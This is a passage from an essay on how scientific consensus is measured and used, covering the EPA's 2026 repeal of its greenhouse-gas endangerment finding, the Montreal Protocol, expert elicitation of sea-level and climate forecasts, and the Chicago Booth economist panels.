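Oreskes wrote her 2004 article to answer this kind of claim. She quoted Christine Whitman, who had run the EPA under George W. Bush, as saying that a review of an agency report had revealed less consensus on climate science. Cook and colleagues opened their 2013 paper with the gap between what scientists thought and what the public believed scientists thought. They shared Luntz's theory of how public opinion changes, but wanted to change it in the opposite direction.

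A count of scientists or papers is quite a good reply to "scientists disagree", because it gives the share who agree and fits in one sentence. But the result becomes less precise as people repeat it. The day after the 2013 paper appeared, the campaign group that then ran Barack Obama's Twitter account posted that 97 per cent of scientists agreed that climate change was "real, man-made and dangerous". The team had counted papers rather than scientists, and its rating scale did not cover whether climate change was dangerous.

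The figure did not bring American legislators to agreement either. In January 2015 the Senate voted 98 to 1 that climate change was real and not a hoax. An amendment added that human activity significantly contributes to climate change, which is close to what 75 of Doran's 77 specialists had accepted. It failed because it needed 60 votes and the count was 50 to 49.

### An American finding, and its repeal

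Scientific agreement has more power when a law makes a decision depend on a scientific question. The United States did this almost by accident with the Clean Air Act, which requires EPA to set standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that the agency judges to contribute to pollution "which may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare".

In 2003 EPA refused a petition to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles under this clause. It argued that the Act covered only local pollution and that the science was still evolving. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments in Massachusetts v. EPA (2007), by five votes to four. As Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026) explain in *Eliminating the Foundation*, a legal analysis from Harvard, the Court held that greenhouse gases fitted the Act's broad definition of an air pollutant. EPA could decline to act only if it found that the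 gases don't contribute to climate change, or reasonably explained why it couldn't decide. It couldn't refuse for other policy reasons, and the Court described the decision left to it as a "scientific judgment".

EPA made that judgment in its endangerment finding of December 2009, concluding that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare and that new vehicles contribute to the problem. It took the science mainly from assessment reports by the IPCC, the US government's climate research programme and the National Research Council. Opponents argued in court that the agency had handed its judgment over to these bodies. In 2012 a federal appeals court called this argument "little more than a semantic trick" and wrote that EPA need not re-prove the existence of the atom whenever it faces a scientific question. Judges could check the agency's reasoning against the evidence in the assessments,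 which a poll could not have provided.

The finding survived Donald Trump's first term. In his second, EPA proposed to rescind it, in a proposal published on 1 August 2025. The agency argued first that it had never had the authority and, alternatively, that the science was too uncertain. To support the second argument, it drew on a report from the Energy Department's Climate Working Group. Guillén and Chemnick (2026) report in *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* that Energy Secretary Chris Wright had handpicked the group's five members, all critics of mainstream climate science.

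Someone who picks a panel of five experts can pick people who will reach a particular conclusion. The US Federal Advisory Committee Act partly guards against this by requiring outside advisory groups to meet openly, release their records and keep a fair balance of views. Two environmental groups sued, and on 30 January 2026 a federal court declared that the working group had violated all three requirements, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's timeline.

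The National Academies, which advise the federal government on science, responded to the proposal with a 135-page review in September 2025. They concluded that the evidence linking emissions to public harm had grown stronger since 2009. The Clean Air Act gives them a role that no pollster has, by requiring EPA to take account of their pertinent findings when it proposes a rule and to explain any important departures from them.

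EPA still went ahead with the repeal. In the final rule, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), it dropped the scientific argument and stated in a footnote that it wasn't relying on the working group's report. It called the Academies' review not pertinent because what the Act authorises is a question of law. EPA now reads "air pollution" in this clause as pollution that does harm through local or regional exposure, and argues that Congress never clearly gave it authority to decide a question as large as climate policy. It intends this conclusion to hold "irrespective of how ongoing scientific debates are ultimately resolved".

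EPA correctly points out in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the legal case that the Supreme Court never reviewed the 2009 finding and has since narrowed agencies' powers. Kranz and colleagues reply that the Court considered and rejected much the same reading of the Act in 2007.

Some of the roughly 572,000 public comments on the proposal addressed consensus itself. Scientific organisations had called the agreement on climate change strong or "overwhelming". EPA noted that some commenters took such statements as evidence of certainty, while others took them as a reason to question the underlying data. Someone who thinks the scientists have formed a closed group will see near-unanimity as evidence of that. A higher percentage won't persuade such a reader, but an explanation of the separate lines of evidence might.

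EPA may have had to change its argument because of the scientific record. Environmental groups had warned that the agency could lose in court if it ignored the Academies, and Guillén and Chemnick think it heeded the warning. The working group's legal troubles are another possible reason. Either way, strong scientific agreement seems to have blocked one argument for the repeal but not another.

EPA did use climate science in a separate argument, that regulating vehicles is futile. Using standard climate models, it estimated that ending all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would lower the global temperature in 2100 by about 0.037 degrees Celsius. It compared this with measured global temperature, which had varied by 0.14 degrees between 2016 and 2025. The comparison is weaker support for the argument than it seems, because year-to-year variation makes a small lasting change hard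 to detect but doesn't cancel it.

The larger difficulty is that almost any single source of emissions looks negligible beside the world's total. In 2009 EPA had estimated that new vehicles produced 4.3 per cent of global emissions and argued that every contributor must do its part. The two administrations could agree on every number here and still disagree about how much a country should spend on its own small share of a common problem.

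### Where the case stands

Health and environmental groups challenged the rule in the federal appeals court in Washington on 18 February 2026, the day EPA published it. Twenty-four states followed in March. The repeal took effect on 20 April.

The case then moved slowly. On 22 April the court set deadlines for preliminary motions but not for the main arguments. Menton (2026), who supports the repeal, describes this with some irritation in *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*. A later motion asked the judges to suspend the repeal while they considered it. On 29 July most of the challengers asked for a 30-day pause, saying that EPA had based its futility argument on modelling that the public had no chance to examine. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog critical of mainstream climate science, reported that by mid-August, six months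 after the first filing, the court had still not scheduled briefs on the merits. By then, a ruling on the merits before the end of 2026 was very unlikely. Analysts quoted in Bloomberg Government's *EPA Endangerment Rollback Primed for Lengthy Legal Road Ahead* (2026) thought the dispute was almost certain to reach the Supreme Court.

Meanwhile, EPA has repealed carbon rules for power plants, according to the environmental law group Earthjustice's *Trump’s EPA Rolled Back the ‘Endangerment Finding.’ We’re Taking Them to Court* (2026). Other groups have also sued over that repeal, according to the American Public Health Association's *EPA Sued Over Repeal of Power Plant Carbon Reduction Rules*.

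Had EPA stuck to the scientific argument, a later administration could have answered a bad finding with a better one. But if the courts accept that the Act gives no authority over greenhouse gases, future administrations won't be able to regulate them under it at all, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program points out. More evidence would make no difference unless Congress changed the law.

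### Is counting worth the trouble?

Critics had argued for years that consensus studies measure the wrong thing. In *Beyond Counting Climate Consensus* (2017), the social scientist Warren Pearce and colleagues called it a distraction to keep measuring agreement that humans cause global warming. They argued that this claim is so minimal that accepting it settles almost nothing about what to do. They also doubted that publicising the level of agreement had achieved much, and thought that its promoters misunderstood how knowledge, the public and policy relate. They wanted experts to focus on the questions people dispute, such as which policies to choose and whose values those policies serve.

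Cook and Oreskes argued in separate replies that Pearce and colleagues had left out the reason for measuring consensus, which was decades of organised effort to make people think that scientists disagreed. Someone who believes the science is unsettled has a sensible reason to wait, so that belief needs correcting before a discussion of policy can get far. Cook also argued that people don't have to choose between talking about consensus and talking about policy.

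On the history, Cook and Oreskes have the better case. The Luntz memo exists, and Oreskes was answering a claim that a head of EPA had made in public. But an answer to a false claim is useful only as long as opponents depend on that claim, and the events of 2026 suit Pearce's side of the argument. EPA abandoned its scientific case and repealed the finding all the same. (How far hearing about consensus changes anyone's mind is a matter for experiments.)

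Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, had gone further in a 2004 article called *How science makes environmental controversies worse*. He argued that more research often widens a dispute instead of narrowing it until the right policy becomes obvious. Nature is complicated enough for different disciplines to produce different bodies of sound facts, and each side in a political fight can pick the ones that suit its values. In the dispute over genetically modified crops, ecologists tended to see the risks of releasing new organisms while plant geneticists tended to see the benefits, and neither group had to be wrong or dishonest. He concluded that people should argue out their conflicting values openly, through politics, and that science becomes useful once they have settled on goals.

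In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the economy or set targets for rich countries without also committing developing ones. These objections were about cost and fairness, so even complete agreement that humans are warming the planet would not have resolved them.

His argument works less well for attribution itself. Different disciplines' answers about the cause of recent warming converged, and opponents who had once argued about the cause had to find something else to argue about. People also can't always settle their goals first, because what they want depends partly on what they think will happen. Few people had any view on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, until chemists suggested in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer.

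### Ozone: a treaty before the evidence was in

The ozone case also shows that governments sometimes need little agreement among scientists to act. The ozone layer screens out ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. According to the 1974 theory, CFCs drift up to the layer intact and break apart there, releasing chlorine that destroys ozone. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply every spring, which no model had predicted.

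Researchers had three competing explanations for the ozone hole: chlorine from CFCs, a change in air currents, and chemical effects of the solar cycle. An expedition based in southern Chile flew instruments into the hole in August and September 1987 to find out which was right. On 16 September, before the expedition had announced any results, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which called for freezing CFC consumption and then halving it by the end of the century. The first results came two weeks later and pointed strongly to chlorine. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the parties had deliberately left the unexplained hole out of their discussions and had accepted real costs to prevent dangers that nobody had yet proved.

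An international assessment published in 1986, with contributions from about 150 scientists, predicted serious ozone loss if CFC production kept growing. The size of the effect remained uncertain, and nobody seems to have considered polling atmospheric chemists, but the assessment gave negotiators a shared picture of the risk.

Other factors made action on ozone much easier than action on climate. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, had decided by 1986 that it could accept international limits. Substitutes looked feasible for most uses. Fossil fuels, by contrast, supplied most of the world's energy, and no comparable substitute was ready in 1992. Montreal therefore shows only that governments can act without certainty when action is relatively easy.

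The negotiators also allowed for error, so the protocol requires its members to review the limits at least every four years in light of new scientific, technical and economic assessments. By the first review, the evidence against CFCs was much stronger. In 1990 the members agreed that rich countries would stop producing them by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996.

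## Climate scientists' numerical forecasts

The ozone negotiators could leave the size of the damage open because later meetings could tighten the limits, but an engineer designing a flood barrier needs an estimate of sea-level rise to choose its height. Computer models still represent some important ice-sheet processes poorly, so several teams have asked specialists for probabilities instead. These forecasts are the closest equivalent in climate research to surveys in which AI researchers predict the future of their field, and they show far less agreement than a 97 per cent consensus.

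### How an elicitation works

A good expert elicitation takes far more effort than a poll. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) describes one such elicitation.

1. They looked for people who had published on ice sheets in the previous five years or so, with a mix of specialisms and few from the same research group. They invited 31, and 22 came, 13 to a workshop in Washington and 9 to one near London.
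2. They sent the experts example questions and an account of the method in advance. At the workshops the experts discussed the questions as a group, to clear up ambiguities, and then answered alone.
3. For each ice sheet, the experts estimated future snowfall, meltwater runoff and the flow of ice into the sea, assuming that warming levelled off at either 2 or 5 degrees. Each answer consisted of three quantiles, values that the expert thought the truth had a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below.
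4. The experts gave the same three numbers for 16 test questions with known answers. In an earlier study, one such question asked how much ice Iceland's main ice caps had gained or lost in 2009–10.
5. The team scored everyone on the test questions, gave more weight to those who did well, and pooled the results. The experts saw a provisional version on the second day and could revise their answers, but few did.

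The test questions are needed because most people's ranges are too narrow. If someone gives ranges meant to contain the truth 98 per cent of the time, the truth should fall outside them 2 per cent of the time. In laboratory studies collected in a 2009 guide from the U.S. Climate Change Science Program, it fell outside between 5 and 50 per cent of the time.

The scoring method comes from Roger Cooke, who also measured how closely experts' errors go together. An expert's three quantiles divide the possible values into four bins. Over many questions, the truth should land in them 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time. Call these expected shares p₁ to p₄, and call the shares that the expert actually gets on N test questions s₁ to s₄. The mismatch is

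D = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

D is zero when the shares match exactly. The accuracy score is the probability that an expert whose ranges were sound would get a D at least this large by bad luck, which statisticians read off a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. With 16 questions, and with misses and hits both split evenly above and below the expert's median, the scores are:

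| Truths outside the expert's 90 per cent range | Accuracy score |
|---|---|
| 0 of 16 | 0.34 |
| 2 of 16 | 0.99 |
| 4 of 16 | 0.40 |
| 6 of 16 | 0.04 |
| 8 of 16 | 0.001 |

An expert can lose marks for being too cautious, as the top row shows, but loses many more for being overconfident. Cooke's method multiplies the accuracy score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, and gives zero weight to anyone whose accuracy score falls below a cutoff. Bamber and colleagues left out the answers of two of the 22 ice experts, who had misread the questions or the baseline. Only eight of the others scored above the cutoff of 0.01, so the published forecasts use only those eight experts' answers.

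The last step averages the experts' probability distributions rather than their quantiles. Suppose one expert is nearly sure that the sea will rise by 10 to 20 cm and another is nearly sure that it will rise by 80 to 90 cm. Averaging their quantiles gives a narrow range of 45 to 55 cm, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the distributions keeps both possibilities.

### Does the weighting help?

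Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, re-examined 49 elicitations on subjects from volcanoes to food prices after Brexit. Of the 516 experts, only 133 gave ranges that passed a standard statistical test at the 5 per cent level. If a survey has no test questions, its readers can't distinguish these experts from the rest.

Good scores weren't just luck. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled each panel's answers among its members a thousand times. The panel's real average accuracy beat 95 per cent of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected if experts differed only by luck.

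To see whether weighting improves the pooled forecast, they set the weights using about 80 per cent of the test questions and checked the result on the rest. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. But the gain came from narrower ranges, since the weighted forecasts had slightly lower statistical accuracy on average (0.43 against 0.54).

Weighting can also change the answer greatly. In a trial run for the ice-sheet study, nine experts estimated the contribution to sea level by 2100 with 3 degrees of warming. The median was 58 cm with equal weights and 31 cm with Cooke's method, which gave all the weight to two of the nine. The weights can be unstable too. When Cooke and colleagues repeatedly left out three of the 16 test questions in the 2018 ice study, seven experts' weights varied between zero and full weight. They conclude that their checks support the method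 in general but can't validate any particular set of weights.

A deeper worry is that the test questions may not resemble the real one. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* points out that it is hard to check experts against known data when the subject is something nobody has ever observed, driven by poorly understood processes. An expert who knows how little anyone measured in Iceland may still be badly wrong about Antarctica. The test can usefully show whether experts give ranges that realistically reflect how little they know, but it does not show that they can foresee a collapse.

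### Climate sensitivity

Two interview studies dealt with climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide in the air doubles. For the first, published in 1995, Granger Morgan and David Keith interviewed 16 leading American climate scientists. According to the Climate Change Science Program's guide, for which Morgan was lead author, all but one broadly agreed about climate sensitivity. They agreed much less about the closely related temperature difference between the equator and the poles, and some even disagreed about whether it would grow or shrink.

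The scientists' agreement on climate sensitivity, but not on the other question, may partly reflect a range that they all knew. The guide notes that scientists had discussed climate sensitivity widely. An official American report had put it at 1.5 to 4.5 degrees in 1979, and that range had barely changed since.

Fifteen years later Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues (2010), in *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories*, interviewed 14 climate scientists face to face. All 14 named cloud behaviour as the largest source of their uncertainty about future temperatures. Even with a moderate increase in greenhouse gases, their median estimates of warming between 2000 and 2050 ranged from 0.8 to 1.8 degrees, and for some pairs of experts the middle halves of their distributions didn't overlap. For any temperature in the gap between those two ranges, one expert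 put the chance of exceeding it below 25 per cent and the other above 75.

The IPCC's 2007 report had called a climate sensitivity of 2 to 4.5 degrees "likely", meaning at least a 66 per cent chance. If the remaining third is split equally between lower and higher values, the chance of more than 4.5 degrees is about 17 per cent. Ten of the 14 experts thought the chance was higher than that.

Most of them also expected the next 20 years of research to reduce their uncertainty only modestly. That forecast can be partly checked. The IPCC widened its likely range in 2013 and then, in 2021, narrowed it to 2.5 to 4 degrees, so the experts seem to have been somewhat too gloomy about research and perhaps about high sensitivity too. (The panel's range isn't the same thing as an individual's uncertainty, so this is only a rough test.)

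### Tipping points

Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, asked about more drastic events, including the loss of most of the Greenland ice sheet, the break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet and the dieback of at least half the Amazon rainforest. They thought the evidence too thin for exact probabilities, so they let experts give a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound is the most an expert would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and the upper bound is the least the expert would sell it for. An expert who gives bounds of 0 and 1 won't bet at any price and is admitting complete ignorance.

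Fifty-two experts took part in 2005 and 2006, and nine of them declined to give any probabilities. Between 10 and 16 experts gave probability ranges for each of the five main events. The ranges differed widely from one expert to the next, and a third of them covered at least half of the scale from 0 to 1.

Kriegler and colleagues could still combine the experts' answers into lower bounds on the chance of setting off at least one of the five events by 2200. The chance was at least 16 per cent if the world warmed by 2 to 4 degrees above its temperature in 2000, and at least 56 per cent if it warmed by more than 4. These figures are deliberately cautious because they allow the weight given to any expert to vary greatly. With equal weights, the lower bounds rise to 36 and 69 per cent. The upper bounds were close to 100 per cent either way, so it would be wrong to report the result as "a 56 per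 cent chance".

People worried about tipping points may have been keener to take part, as the paper acknowledges. But the participants weren't uniformly alarmed. For the lowest level of warming, 71 per cent of their lower bounds were zero.

### Ice sheets

Bamber and colleagues' pooled forecasts for the ice sheets' contribution to sea level, in centimetres above the level in 2000, have very long upper tails:

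| Year | 2 °C: median (90 per cent range) | 5 °C: median (90 per cent range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 10 (1–27) | 12 (1–38) |
| 2100 | 26 (3–81) | 51 (7–178) |
| 2200 | 72 (5–231) | 130 (5–750) |
| 2300 | 120 (0–426) | 225 (14–988) |

Adding the expansion of warming seawater, melting glaciers and water stored on land brings the median total sea-level rise for 2100 to 111 cm with 5 degrees of warming. The top of the 90 per cent range is 238 cm.

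The experts had become less certain over time. In a similar exercise in 2012, the 90 per cent range for a warming of about 3.5 degrees was 10 to 84 cm. Over the next six years, research suggested new ways for ice to disappear quickly, such as tall ice cliffs collapsing under their own weight. Learning more about a subject can justify a wider range, so the people who give narrow ranges don't always know the most.

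The same 22 people also said what they thought had caused recent ice loss. Eighteen attributed Greenland's accelerating loss largely or entirely to outside influences such as warming, rather than to natural fluctuations. For West Antarctica, seven favoured outside influences, seven favoured natural fluctuations and eight gave them equal weight.

Wide disagreement about extremes doesn't undermine the consensus on what caused recent warming. In surveys, around nine in ten climate specialists, or more, attribute most of that warming to humans. Thermometers all over the world have already recorded the rise, and "most" leaves plenty of room for error, so a scientist who thinks that doubling carbon dioxide brings 2 degrees of warming and one who thinks it brings 5 can both accept the attribution. The height of the sea in 2200 depends on the very things they disagree about, so their agreement on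 attribution doesn't make a forecast of two metres more credible.

### What the IPCC did with the ice-sheet judgments

The IPCC labels its findings in two ways. Likelihood terms such as "likely" stand for probabilities, while confidence terms describe the quality and agreement of the evidence. One can be highly confident that an event is improbable, such as rolling two sixes.

For its 2021 report on the physical science, the panel based its main sea-level projections on processes it understood with at least medium confidence. With very high emissions, these projections gave a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100. A separate set, which the panel labelled low confidence, drew on Bamber and colleagues' elicitation and on a model of Antarctica with collapsing ice cliffs. This raised the upper end of the likely range to 1.6 metres. In the summary that governments approved, the panel said,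 again with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 couldn't be ruled out.

Bamber and colleagues had argued that planners who look only at the likely range will misjudge the danger, because as much as a third of the probability can lie outside it. They have a point, and the separate projections partly address it. The separation also lets readers see which numbers rest mainly on testable physics and which rely on the judgment of a few people. However, readers can easily mistake "low confidence" for "improbable", when it describes the evidence and gives no probability.

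Elicitation can also expose overconfidence in the IPCC's ranges. In 2005 Morgan and others asked 24 specialists how strongly aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air, were affecting the Earth's energy balance. The Climate Change Science Program's guide compares their answers with the IPCC's 2007 report. Thirteen of the 24 gave a range that extended below the IPCC's, and seven gave one that extended above it, even on a generous reading of the IPCC's figures. In its advice to authors, the IPCC warned that groups tend to converge on a value and become too sure of it.

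The same guide advises against pooling when experts disagree, because the outlier may be right. It recommends working through each expert's view to see whether the differences matter for the decision. This is a reasonable alternative to Cooke's weights when there are only a few views, but it leaves the engineer with several possible heights for the flood barrier.

### Polling IPCC authors about future warming

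In May 2024 the *Guardian* published a poll of people who had been lead authors or review editors for the IPCC since 2018. Table.Media's *Survey* (2024) reports that 380 of 843 replied, and that only 6 per cent thought the world could still meet the 1.5-degree target. About 77 per cent expected at least 2.5 degrees of warming.

Wynes, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked IPCC authors similar questions in late 2022 for *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts*, and 211 of 909 completed the survey. The median forecast of peak warming by 2100 was 2.7 degrees, and 86 per cent expected more than 2 degrees. Adjusting for gender, continent and field made little difference.

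The answers about warming and net-zero emissions don't fit together, though. The median respondent expected the world to reach net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2075. In the scenarios that the IPCC reviews, a date that early goes with less than 2 degrees of warming. Respondents may have distrusted the scenarios or the climate models, or some may not have known how the two quantities relate. Wynes and colleagues also suggest a framing effect, since one question asks about a success and the other about a failure. A quick online survey records inconsistent answers without following up on them. An interviewer could have asked about the mismatch, and Kriegler and colleagues' questionnaire automatically checked for inconsistent answers.

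The respondents also misjudged one another's views. Whether they expected a lot of warming or a little, they tended to believe that their colleagues expected the same. An individual IPCC author is therefore not a reliable source on what most IPCC authors think.

The larger problem is that a glaciologist asked to forecast the temperature in 2100 has to guess what governments will do for the rest of the century, and training in physics is little help with that. Bamber and colleagues fixed the warming in advance so that glaciologists would have to judge only how ice responds. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, a 2014 paper by Morgan, distinguishes topics on which some experts know enough to base a prediction on from topics on which nobody does, and climate policy in the 2070s looks like one of the latter.

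The respondents' expectations may repeat published estimates. Their median of 2.7 degrees matches the projection by Climate Action Tracker, a group that follows national policies, for the policies then in force. If many respondents had that figure in mind, the survey mostly shows that they doubted governments would do more. Answers also varied by field. Respondents who work on cutting emissions gave a median 40 per cent chance of reaching 3 degrees, compared with 60 per cent among those who work on impacts and adaptation. It isn't obvious which group has the more relevant expertise.

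Wynes and colleagues ask readers not to treat the answers as simple forecasts. The survey is useful as a measure of opinion among people who write influential reports, and their pessimism probably affected which scenarios they chose to study. For a forecast, it would make more sense to ask one group about the politics and another about the physics. Ho, Budescu and colleagues, in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, asked experts for probabilities of different emission levels in 2100, both under business as usual and with a climate policy in place. Combining answers like these with expert estimates of climate sensitivity would give a temperature forecast that showed how much of the disagreement was about policy and how much was about the climate's response to emissions.

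## Standing panels of economists

Economists are often asked questions that their expertise only partly covers, like a physicist who has to guess at politics to predict the temperature in 2100. They know a fair amount about how a tariff affects prices but much less about what the economy will do next year. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business has polled standing panels of economists on both kinds of question since September 2011, and it publishes each member's vote by name.

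### How the Clark Center polls work

The first panel was American and belonged to Booth's Initiative on Global Markets, so older articles call it the IGM Forum. The school's Kent A. Clark Center for Global Markets now runs it, along with a European panel and a finance panel. The center polls more than 80 economists on the American and European panels and, according to its *Finance Panel* page, over 40 finance professors on the third.

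According to the student newspaper Chicago Maroon, the organisers chose members for their expertise in public policy and for geographic and political diversity. The American panel began with equal numbers from seven leading departments: Berkeley, Chicago, Harvard, MIT, Princeton, Stanford and Yale. Because the members weren't drawn at random, its votes can't support a margin of error for economists in general. They show what a few dozen prominent academics think, and the published list of members shows who did not answer.

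According to Gordon and Dahl's *Views among Economists* (2013), the organisers of a poll usually send panel members a draft statement, and members can object to vague wording. Each member then chooses an answer from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with "uncertain" in the middle, or declares no opinion. Members also rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and can add a comment. Since September 2022, the statements have used "substantial" and "measurable" to describe the size of an effect. A substantial effect is big enough to matter for the behaviour in question, while a measurable one has a clear direction but experts might dispute whether it is substantial.

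The panels can respond quickly to news. The Clark Center's *Nvidia* (2026) poll is dated 1 December, after Jensen Huang had left his job as the chipmaker's chief executive and returned to it. The poll asked finance professors whether the share price's reaction to his departure was a credible guide to how investors had reassessed the company.

### From votes to percentages

In April 2024 President Joe Biden called for tripling the tariffs on Chinese steel and aluminium. Clark Center's *Tariffs* poll put three statements about this idea to the American panel. The last was that the gains for the American economy would "measurably outweigh the losses". Counting up the published votes gives:

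| Answer | Members | Share of all 46 | Total confidence | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 1 | 2% | 5 | 2% |
| Agree | 1 | 2% | 8 | 4% |
| Uncertain | 7 | 15% | 34 | 15% |
| Disagree | 23 | 50% | 114 | 51% |
| Strongly disagree | 8 | 17% | 63 | 28% |
| No opinion | 1 | 2% | – | – |
| Did not answer | 5 | 11% | – | – |

The Clark Center weights each answer by adding up the confidence of everyone who gave it and dividing by the total confidence of everyone who responded. "Disagree" and "strongly disagree" together come to (114 + 63) / 224, or 79 per cent, compared with 31 of 46, or 67 per cent, unweighted.

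Opposition is 12 points higher in the weighted chart than in the unweighted one, mostly because the two use different denominators. The unweighted charts include members who didn't answer and the weighted ones leave them out, as the Clark Center's *Methodology* page explains. Among the 40 members who voted on the scale, the 31 opponents make up 78 per cent before weighting, so weighting by confidence added only about one and a half points.

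Confidence did make the opposition look more intense. The eight who strongly disagreed had an average confidence of 7.9, compared with 5.0 for the 23 who disagreed. A pstblog analysis (2016) of 7,024 votes found that economists were generally more confident when they chose a "strongly" answer, so weighting votes by confidence counts strength of opinion twice to some extent.

Weighting answers by confidence relies on members to rate themselves, whereas Roger Cooke's method for expert elicitation weights experts by how well they answer test questions. Gordon and Dahl found that self-rated confidence carries some information. It was about 1.2 points higher on questions with a large research literature than on those with none, and 0.7 points higher among specialists in the subject. But economists with doctorates from Chicago also rated themselves about 1.5 points higher than otherwise similar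 colleagues with doctorates from Berkeley, and men rated themselves a third of a point higher than women. Without test questions, nobody can tell whether the more confident members are right more often.

The comments are often more useful than the weights. Larry Samuelson of Yale was one of the two who agreed that the gains would outweigh the losses, but he commented that tariffs are "an inefficient employment program". He may have misread the statement, and nobody would have noticed in an anonymous poll.

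The panel's other two votes show that economists who agree about how a tariff works can still disagree about what a particular tariff will do. Of the 41 members, 34 agreed that the tariffs would raise prices for American producers and consumers, and one disagreed. David Autor of MIT wrote, "Hard to see how this could fail." Only 17 agreed that the tariffs would measurably raise employment in the American steel industry over five years, while 15 were uncertain and 9 disagreed. Several pointed out that buyers could switch to steel from other countries, or that machines could do much of the extra work in American mills.

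### When economists agree

Gordon and Dahl tested whether the panel's agreement reflects evidence. They took 80 questions from roughly its first year and treated the more popular side of each as the consensus. Only 6 per cent of answers were on the opposite side, and 32 of the questions had no such answers.

Their definition of consensus was generous, because "uncertain" didn't count as dissent. When asked whether the Federal Reserve's new policies would add at least 1 per cent to growth in 2012, 41 per cent were uncertain and 54 per cent disagreed, and they counted this as complete consensus. If "uncertain" is treated as a separate position from "agree" and "disagree", 30 per cent of the answers departed from the consensus.

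In *Consensus in economics and biology*, Collins compares the 6 per cent with surveys in which similarly few climate scientists doubted that humans were behind climate change. The figures aren't directly comparable. About a quarter of the panel's answers were "uncertain", and leaving those out, as John Cook's team left out papers that took no position, gives agreement of about 92 per cent. The panel's votes also decided which side counted as the consensus, whereas a climate pollster fixes the proposition beforehand and may find that most scientists reject it.

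Panelists were more certain and agreed more on questions that had been studied extensively. The share of "uncertain" answers was 25 percentage points lower on questions with a large past literature than on those with none, and the share of answers against the consensus was 8 points lower. Opinion was most evenly divided on whether cheap gas from fracking would significantly increase American exports, a subject with little research and no obvious partisan position. These results are what one would expect if evidence produces agreement. However, Gordon and Dahl judged the size of each literature themselves, and the test would be stronger if someone who hadn't seen the votes had done so.

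They also looked for political camps but found no clusters of like-minded members. Economists from the same department were no more likely than others to vote alike. On questions where a believer in free markets might be expected to disagree with someone more worried about inequality or market failure, the votes fitted a model in which any given answer was as likely to come from one member as from another.

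Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy reanalysed the panel in *Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession* (2016) and reached a different conclusion. They found an ideological dimension in the answers, related to members' party ties and departments. Economists who were closer in professional networks also had more similar views.

Both studies can be largely right, because economists can be spread across the political spectrum without forming two distinct groups, and their positions on it can still help predict their votes. Those positions make little difference when nearly everyone gives the same answer, and more when the evidence is thin.

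Economists' political differences are easier to see in polls about what governments should do. *An Amazing Consensus among Economists*, a post on the blog Bet On It, contrasts Gordon and Dahl's result with a survey of economics professors on 17 kinds of government intervention. Democrats and Republicans often gave quite different answers, and only 49.3 per cent of the professors opposed raising the minimum wage. Two economists can agree on how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate and still answer such a poll differently, because one cares more about the people who keep their jobs.

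Agreement may also depend on who made a claim. In *Who Said or What Said?* (2023), Mohsen Javdani and Ha-Joon Chang asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries to rate statements by well-known economists. They randomly kept the real author's name, replaced it with a less mainstream one, or removed it. Replacing the name reduced agreement by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and removing it reduced agreement by about a third of a standard deviation. Yet 82 per cent of participants had said that people should judge a statement only by its content.

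The names affected specialists about as much as everyone else. Trusting a respected colleague is reasonable for someone who doesn't know the subject, but it is harder to excuse in a specialist. Clark Center statements have no author attached, so this bias can't affect the votes directly. It does suggest that some members formed their opinions by following the same authorities. If so, forty votes contain fewer than forty separate judgments. Gordon and Dahl measured how members departed from the panel's overall pattern, and an error that everyone shares is part of that pattern, so their data can't settle whether this happened.

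Surveys of the American Economic Association's members cover a much wider group and go back to 1976. *A Confusion of Economists?* (Kearl and colleagues, 1979) reported the first, which found more agreement about how prices work than about managing the whole economy or about value judgements. In the 1990 survey, about 93 per cent agreed, at least with provisos, that tariffs and import quotas usually reduce general welfare, and about 79 per cent agreed that a minimum wage raises unemployment among young and unskilled workers. After some well-known studies found little or no job loss, agreement on the minimum wage fell to about 74 per cent by 2000, a small change but consistent with the new evidence.

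In the 2020 round, 1,422 members responded. Doris Geide-Stevenson and Alvaro La Parra-Perez found that agreement had grown on many propositions, including those supporting policies to reduce inequality. New evidence could have caused this increase, but so could a shift to the left within the profession.

### The recession that didn't come

The Clark Center also surveys macroeconomists with the *Financial Times*. In June 2022, when inflation was at its highest in about 40 years and the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates quickly, nearly 70 per cent of those surveyed expected a recession in 2023, according to the newspaper's report (reposted by Energy Bulletin).

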